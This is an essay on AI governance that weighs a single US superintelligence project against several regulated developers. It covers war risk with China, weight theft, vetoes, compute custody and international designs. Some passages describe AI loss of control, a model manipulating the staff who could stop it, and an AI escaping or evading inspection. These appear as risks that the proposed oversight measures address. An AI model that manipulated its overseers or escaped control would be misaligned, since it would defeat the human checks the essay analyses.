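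The first consequence is a danger of war. A military advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it can defeat nuclear weapons, so China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers or chip factories before the project finished, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger:

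- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no race to win.
- The project might stay secret, but its construction, electricity use and hiring would be very hard to hide.
- China might expect to win the race itself, but then the American lead would be too small to spend on safety.

The American lead disappears if China can steal the project's work, but security good enough to prevent theft gives China more reason to attack. Concentrating development under heavy security also makes the project easier to destroy in one strike.

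The second consequence is a greater danger of losing control of AI. To gain a decisive advantage, an AI would have to surpass other countries' AI as well as their armies. That probably requires extremely fast progress, which leaves researchers little time to develop methods of control. If those methods failed, then by assumption no army could stop the AI.

Even if the AI obeyed its controllers, they would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. They could use that advantage to end democracy at home, even though the project was meant to protect it from Chinese dictatorship.

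Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might race anyway. The government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the government doesn't, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. Racing looks like the smaller risk. But it looks like the larger one if it also brings a 12 percent chance of a ruinous war, or if an agreement would lower the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent.

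They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, their term for an assurance game. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (The paper's table swaps the last two payoffs, but its text makes the intended order clear.) If p is the chance that the other country will hold back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so even fairly unreliable verification could be enough.

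### Premises a supporter could reject

That calculation depends on a lone winner getting only 2. A government that cares only about survival might value winning alone that low, but one that wants to dominate the world could value it at more than 10. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections would have to be much stricter.

Supporters could also deny that superintelligence would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent AI. War would then be less likely, but so would the disaster a race is supposed to prevent. Someone could still want a national project for its economic benefits, or because one careful developer seems safer than five.

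Another reply is that China wouldn't attack. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. This also weakens the claim that there is no reason to race an unaware rival, because China might understand the danger two years later, when a head start would be useful. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and China might take a similar risk if it saw American AI improving explosively.

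A supporter might accept that fast progress is dangerous and argue that this is why the United States needs a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed using part of that lead to work on alignment at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if the government wants to use the lead that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

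The most important reply to Katzke and Futerman is that a single project doesn't have to race. Their argument is mainly against racing, and several American companies racing toward superintelligence might frighten China just as much as a single project would. Centralization adds a clearer signal of intent, an easier target and a greater danger to democracy. But a project that included China, or moved slowly under an agreement, would avoid much of the danger they describe.

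Regulating many developers might also reduce the pressure to cut corners. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither had to fear the other cutting corners. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan's creators think a slower pace would ease problems including the concentration of AI power in both countries and companies.

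### Safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should create a single project, but describes how to make one safer. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by contacting an official on duty. That official would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who requested the stop might have to justify it within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. If they could not settle the matter, a board would decide whether to resume training.

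The board would also have to approve each major step by more than a simple majority. The suggested checkpoints come before and after the first stage of training, before the project uses a model internally, and before a model gets access to new systems or data. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse expects nobody will be able to make a convincing case for the most advanced models in time, and that pauses will probably be necessary. A government that founded the project to beat China would therefore have to accept rules that might make it wait indefinitely.

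Some features would also limit abuse of power. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and a three-person panel would review them. An inspector general could investigate the project and report to Congress. Technical experts rather than military officers would sit on the board, and Congress would give the board's decisions legal force. One model for choosing board members is the board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities, where no more than three of the five members may belong to the same party.

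These are good precautions against an honest mistake but much weaker against a president who wants to misuse the project. The president would nominate the board and command the agencies around it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another model for the design, is supposed to be independent, but President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. None of these features replaces a competing developer. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning for an internal coup but leaves the wider problem of concentrated power for others to study.

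### What each alternative asks of government

A government has to judge safety cases, protect secrets, hire scarce experts and resist pressure to hurry whether it regulates several developers or runs one project. A regulator also has to find out what companies are hiding. A government that runs its own project avoids much of that problem, but it has to manage the research or supervise a contractor, and restrain an organization it wants to succeed.

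Running a single project well and regulating five companies well take many of the same abilities, so Davidson and Hadshar think a government that could do one could probably do the other. The choice between them therefore matters most when the government is mediocre or worse, and the important question is how easily someone could correct its failures under each system.

| Failure | Several regulated developers | Single project |
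|---|---|---|
| The government is too cautious | Companies can appeal, and Congress can loosen the rules | No domestic competitor shows what people are missing |
| The government is careless | A release or escape may be irreversible, but other developers can help respond | An escape may be irreversible, and few outsiders have comparable models or skills |
| Insiders abuse their power | Courts, rivals and the government can act against a company | The offenders may control the agencies that should stop them |
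| The public changes its mind | Congress can reduce the number of licenses | Somebody has to create new competitors |

The second row contains the best argument for a single project. A bad rule is easy to amend, but if it lets one of five companies publish a dangerous model, the amendment comes too late. A careless regulator also has more chances to fail when it oversees several developers. In the other three rows, the single project's failures are harder to correct.

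The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, shows how slow correction can be. It developed nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and was responsible for the safety of both. Congress did not separate nuclear regulation from promotion until 1974. While the commission tested bombs in the open air in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, it assured people living downwind that they were in no danger. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent, but in 1987 an appeals court ruled that the victims could not sue over policy decisions like these. Congress began compensating them in 1990. American democracy eventually corrected many of the commission's failures, but it might not be able to do the same with a project that controlled superintelligence.

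Moving from several developers to one is also easier than moving back. A government with a working licensing system could cancel all but one license fairly quickly if the danger grew. The risk of waiting is that a sudden takeover in a crisis would probably go badly, so the government would need a plan beforehand. But splitting up a single project would mean dividing its staff, chips and models against the wishes of whoever ran it. The US government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984, almost ten years after the Justice Department sued, and AT&T was a private company with no military backing.

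## Which tasks need one authority even if many developers remain?

A government can more easily merge several developers later than split up a single project, so it should centralize no more than a task requires. It could centralize at least four things, and most proposals involve only some of them.

### Four degrees of centralization

The mildest form of centralization is to have one authority set rules for every developer, such as how well they must guard their models. The authority relies on developers to comply and on the courts to punish those that don't. An authority with a veto can also forbid a training run or a release, but a developer that ignores the veto still has the chips and the weights to go ahead.

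An authority with custody physically controls computing power or model weights. Companies still design the models, but they might have to train them in data centers that the authority guards, or need its key to decrypt the finished weights. This lets the authority stop a company that refuses to obey. If the authority also has a monopoly on development, it employs nearly everyone who knows how to build the most capable models.

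Each of these powers can prevent more harm than the one before, but is also more dangerous if abused. A corrupt rule-maker can favor a friend's company. A corrupt custodian can copy everyone's models, though the companies might notice and object. A corrupt sole developer is harder to catch, because few outsiders know enough to recognize what it is doing.

### Protecting weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without training it and can ignore any license or veto. RAND, a research organization, grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. Level 3 protection is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers.

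One argument for a single project is that when several developers have similar models, thieves need to steal from only one of them. A critic of Davidson and Hadshar supposed that hackers would have a 50 percent chance of stealing a single project's model. If the hackers had to divide their efforts among three companies with similar models, the chance might be 33 percent for each. The chance of at least one theft would then be 1 − 0.67³, or 70 percent. To bring that combined risk down to 50 percent, each company would have to reduce its own to about 21 percent. Companies also differ in how much they invest in security, and hackers can choose the weakest.

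But a single project might attract stronger attacks. Davidson and Hadshar expect China would see an American merger as a sign that AI was decisive, and would try harder and sooner to steal the weights. A commenter objected that a model of a given capability is worth the same to a thief no matter who built it. Davidson and Hadshar replied that the merger would change China's beliefs about how important AI was. They therefore think centralization would protect the weights better against weaker thieves than against China.

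A single project could have more weak points than several companies. In one of their examples, a spy could recruit from 300 people across three companies of 100 employees each, while a national project to beat China might employ 1,000.

A single project would probably still be more secure, but the government needs to know whether several projects could be secure enough. Davidson and Hadshar expect that it could bring two to five projects to security level 4 and perhaps level 5. IFP cites RAND's estimate that a data center for running models at these levels would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept, or $277 million to $345 million on a larger scale. Five of the larger ones would cost at most about $1.7 billion, which is little compared with the trillion dollars that the largest training run could cost by 2030 on current trends, according to Forethought. However, a secure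 data center for training would have to be far larger than one for running finished models.

IFP recommends that the government build a prototype site where companies could transfer their most sensitive weights in an emergency. The companies would remain independent competitors while the government guarded their most dangerous models. Decryption could require one key from the company and another from the government, so that the government could not use a model on its own. The sites should not all depend on the same equipment, because one flaw could then expose every company's weights.

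Even when a model's weights are guarded, others can copy some of its capabilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that three American security agencies say China-based companies are doing this. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months and cites an industry estimate that preventing distillation could add about seven more. A single project that sold access to its models would have the same problem. Several companies would need a common rule, because a company that turns away suspicious customers achieves little if its rivals serve them.

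Strong protection against theft therefore requires binding standards for every frontier developer, and probably government custody of the most dangerous weights, but not a single developer.

### Stopping at a dangerous threshold

Suppose models above a certain level could automate AI research, and nobody knows how to control the result. Company A reaches this level in January, B in March and C in May. A Chinese developer will reach it in September, eight months after A.

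If A stops alone, it can wait only until March before B overtakes it. If a regulator can stop every American developer at the threshold, all three can wait until September. The veto lets A use the country's eight-month lead instead of its own two-month lead. These gaps are realistic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

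A merged project would have the same eight months, plus any lead it gained by pooling the companies' chips. Fewer people would have to agree to stop it. It would also employ the experts best able to investigate a warning sign, many of whom might rather work for a company than a regulator. A participant in the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's essay thought a single project would be easier to stop, but added that a government could also easily pause several companies if it already supervised them closely.

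Unlike a monopoly, the veto would let B and C catch up with A. By September, all three would be waiting at the same level. The prospect of losing its lead gives A a reason to lobby against the rule beforehand. If the regulator then let everyone restart on the same day, they would begin a race with no one ahead. It could instead let A restart two months before B and four months before C, or limit how fast all three advance once the stop ends.

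Neither a veto nor a national monopoly can make the Chinese developer wait. IFP thinks better export controls, stronger security and measures against distillation might at best extend the American lead to more than two years. Lifland and the AI Futures Project expect making AI safe to take many years, so they want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Under their plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. If making AI safe does take that long, regulated companies and a national monopoly would both run out of time, and only an international authority could give developers enough.

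### Development too fast or secret to follow

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. IFP considers the possibility that automated research could produce a jump as large as the one from Claude Mythos every week, or even every day. With weekly jumps, a regulator that took 21 days to examine a model would be three jumps behind when it finished.

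A slow regulator is nearly useless if the developer can continue until someone objects, and it slows development if the developer must wait for permission at every step. With reviews required at every step, a developer that did a week of research before each 21-day review would make one jump every four weeks instead of one every week. A foreign rival that was eight months behind and worked at the original speed would then catch up in just under 11 months.

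The speed limit and the evaluators inside companies that Amodei has proposed would work well together, because the limit would give the evaluators time to understand what they see.

Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with very fast progress, and compares the problem to a military campaign, where field commanders must use their own judgment. A company might meet regularly with a government task force, host officials on its premises or answer to a board that monitored it continuously. These arrangements leave development with the company, but officials who work there every day may come to share its point of view.

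Secrecy is a harder problem, because the regulator can't make developers wait at a step it doesn't know about. Custody of computing power would help. If companies had to train their models in data centers run by the authority, it could see how many chips each job used and cut off any job it hadn't approved. The authority could still miss a discovery that needed only a few chips.

Several countries could share this control. Bostrom describes data centers that keep running only while they receive signed messages from enough countries. The purpose is to discourage the US government from seizing a company, but the method could also enforce a safety agreement. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the data centers down.

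A single project's director could act on a warning without persuading another organization. But the director would depend on reports from staff, and if AI did research faster than people could read it, the director would understand it no better than an inspector in the same building. A law could give that inspector the power to stop work immediately. A monopoly on development would be necessary only if outsiders could not understand the warnings in time, and even then it would help only if insiders understood them and were willing to stop.

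### Designs between licensing and monopoly

The proposals below centralize different powers. The column on problems assumes that each arrangement works as intended.

| Design | What one authority controls | Problems it addresses | How someone could abuse it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar's approval body | A veto over larger training runs | Racing, coordination and misalignment draws, but release only indirectly | Officials favor some companies or keep out newcomers | Change the law or replace the officials |
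| Davidson and Hadshar's pretraining-only project | The first stage of development | Racing, coordination and draws at that stage, and release if it keeps the weights | Staff secretly use the best models for themselves | License other companies to pretrain, once they have rebuilt their teams |
| A public developer, suggested by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Only its own models | Racing, if companies respond by slowing down | Officials use its models for political ends | Close it or sell it |
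| Forethought's international project | Frontier development and its weights | All four, within member countries | The United States takes it over, or members dominate outsiders | Renegotiate the treaty |
| Bostrom's Open Global Investment with several companies | Rules, and a veto if the government wants one | International racing to some extent, and the rest only through government rules | The government seizes a company, or investors block safety rules | Change the rules, within the promises made to investors |

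The approval body is the mildest of these designs that can stop every domestic developer. Any developer would need its permission to train a significantly more capable AI. The definition of "significantly" matters, because a developer could otherwise make many small improvements without ever needing approval. A commenter on the same essay favored a closer arrangement proposed by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in which a coalition develops several AGIs together, for example by training them at the same time on separate computers. That would reduce racing and avoid concentrating power in one project, but it would still create several chances of misalignment.

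Under Davidson and Hadshar's pretraining-only design, one project would train the basic models and test their safety. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access, so customers would still benefit from competition. Because the project could not sell anything itself, it could not charge monopoly prices or use profits for lobbying.

The main weakness is that the project would also be allowed to turn its models into research agents for its own work. Its staff could therefore have better AI than anyone else in the country, and only outside monitoring would keep them from using it for other purposes. Companies might also shift their racing to the later stages of training. IFP notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards after pretraining, now takes a lot of computing power. Companies could introduce new misalignment as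 they competed to make the models more capable at that stage. If they received the weights to work on, there would also be more copies to steal and more companies able to publish them.

A public developer could set an example of caution and train experts who might later work for a regulator. But it would add another chance of someone building a misaligned AI, and it could not make any company stop.

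The philosopher William MacAskill drafted the Intelsat-style project for Forethought. The United States would have 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would split 15 percent. Countries in good standing would get 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to its AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could join, but not as a founder, and the project would still have a rival if China stayed outside and kept developing AI.

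Only countries would vote, in proportion to their shares, and this could weaken one of the checks on the United States. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, need a two-thirds majority. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two-thirds. The main voting check would then be the separate requirement that six of the nine founders agree. The treaty could avoid this by fixing the American vote at 52 percent regardless of who bought the other shares.

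The first treaty would be temporary, and members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In principle, a deadline makes reversal easier, but a government that had gained control of superintelligence by then would have little reason to negotiate.

### Open Global Investment

The AGI companies in Bostrom's model could sell some shares that carry one vote and others that carry 10 or 1,000 votes, and limit how much any country could own. Foreign governments that expected a share of the profits would have less reason to race against the companies or sabotage them. A project would need the consent of both the company and its host government, while a nationalized project would need only the government's.

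Ownership would still be very unequal. Bostrom estimates that a project owned equally by all Americans would have a Gini coefficient of 0.96 across the world's population, where 1 is complete inequality. The figure for existing stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be only slightly more equal.

Shareholding does little about the four problems within a country. Investors in one company still gain if it beats the others, and Bostrom concedes that if one company declines to sell a harmful product, a rival may sell it. The government can impose safety rules and stop development until companies meet them, but the model doesn't specify the rules. Bostrom's framework would also let the government license only the leading company if that company needed time to make its AI safe.

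*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* collects several objections. Governments may be unable to promise credibly that they will never seize a company that controls AGI. The researcher Wei Dai objects that the investment model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the danger. Bostrom replies that it might be bad to punish people retroactively for following the incentives society gave them, and that governments could still raise taxes on the profits. He also accepts that a different proposal would suit a pause better.

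Promises not to nationalize companies attract investors and protect against a power grab, but they would also make it harder to centralize development later, even if the danger had grown. A government that adopted this model should therefore reserve the right to suspend development and make the terms clear to investors from the start.

### When only a monopoly would be safe

Some people who expect alignment to be very hard think that none of these intermediate designs is safe enough. This is the view behind the urn argument and the worldwide facility that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, and it follows if all of these assumptions are true:

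- One misaligned AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe even if every other AI were aligned.
- Tests and inspections would miss many misaligned models.
- Developers' failures are independent enough that having fewer developers would greatly reduce the danger.
- The monopoly would cover every country that could build such AI, and nobody could steal its models.
- The people in charge would be at least as careful as regulated companies, and would stop when the evidence required it.
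- The danger of concentrating so much power is smaller than the danger of misalignment that the monopoly would remove.
- Governments could not, or should not, simply stop everyone from building such AI.

Under these assumptions, a veto is not enough because the regulator would sometimes approve a misaligned model, and each additional developer would give it another chance to do so. Custody would not be enough either, because guarding a model does not make it aligned.

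This argument gets stronger as alignment gets harder, but only up to a point. In the earlier example of five developers with independent 5 percent risks, replacing them with one project lowers the chance of at least one misaligned AI from 22.6 to 5 percent. If each model's risk is 33 percent, the chance falls from 86 to 33 percent, which is close to the largest reduction possible. But if each model's risk is 90 percent, the chance falls only from nearly 100 to 90 percent.

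This helps explain why some of the most pessimistic researchers don't want a monopoly. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. They rate an American national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and low-risk only for misuse. They prefer an international halt that would last until researchers had good reason to think they could proceed safely, which might take decades.

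Amodei rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. Someone who agrees can still accept the urn argument, but must also ask whether a monopoly or a common rule would do more to make each model safer. A monopoly would have the advantage of training fewer models, but could lose it by making its staff careless.

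The assumption that the monopoly covers every capable country is especially hard to satisfy. Governments would first have to agree on who may train advanced AI and find a way to stop everyone else. With those powers, they could also halt all development and wait for good evidence that the one permitted project would be safe before opening it.
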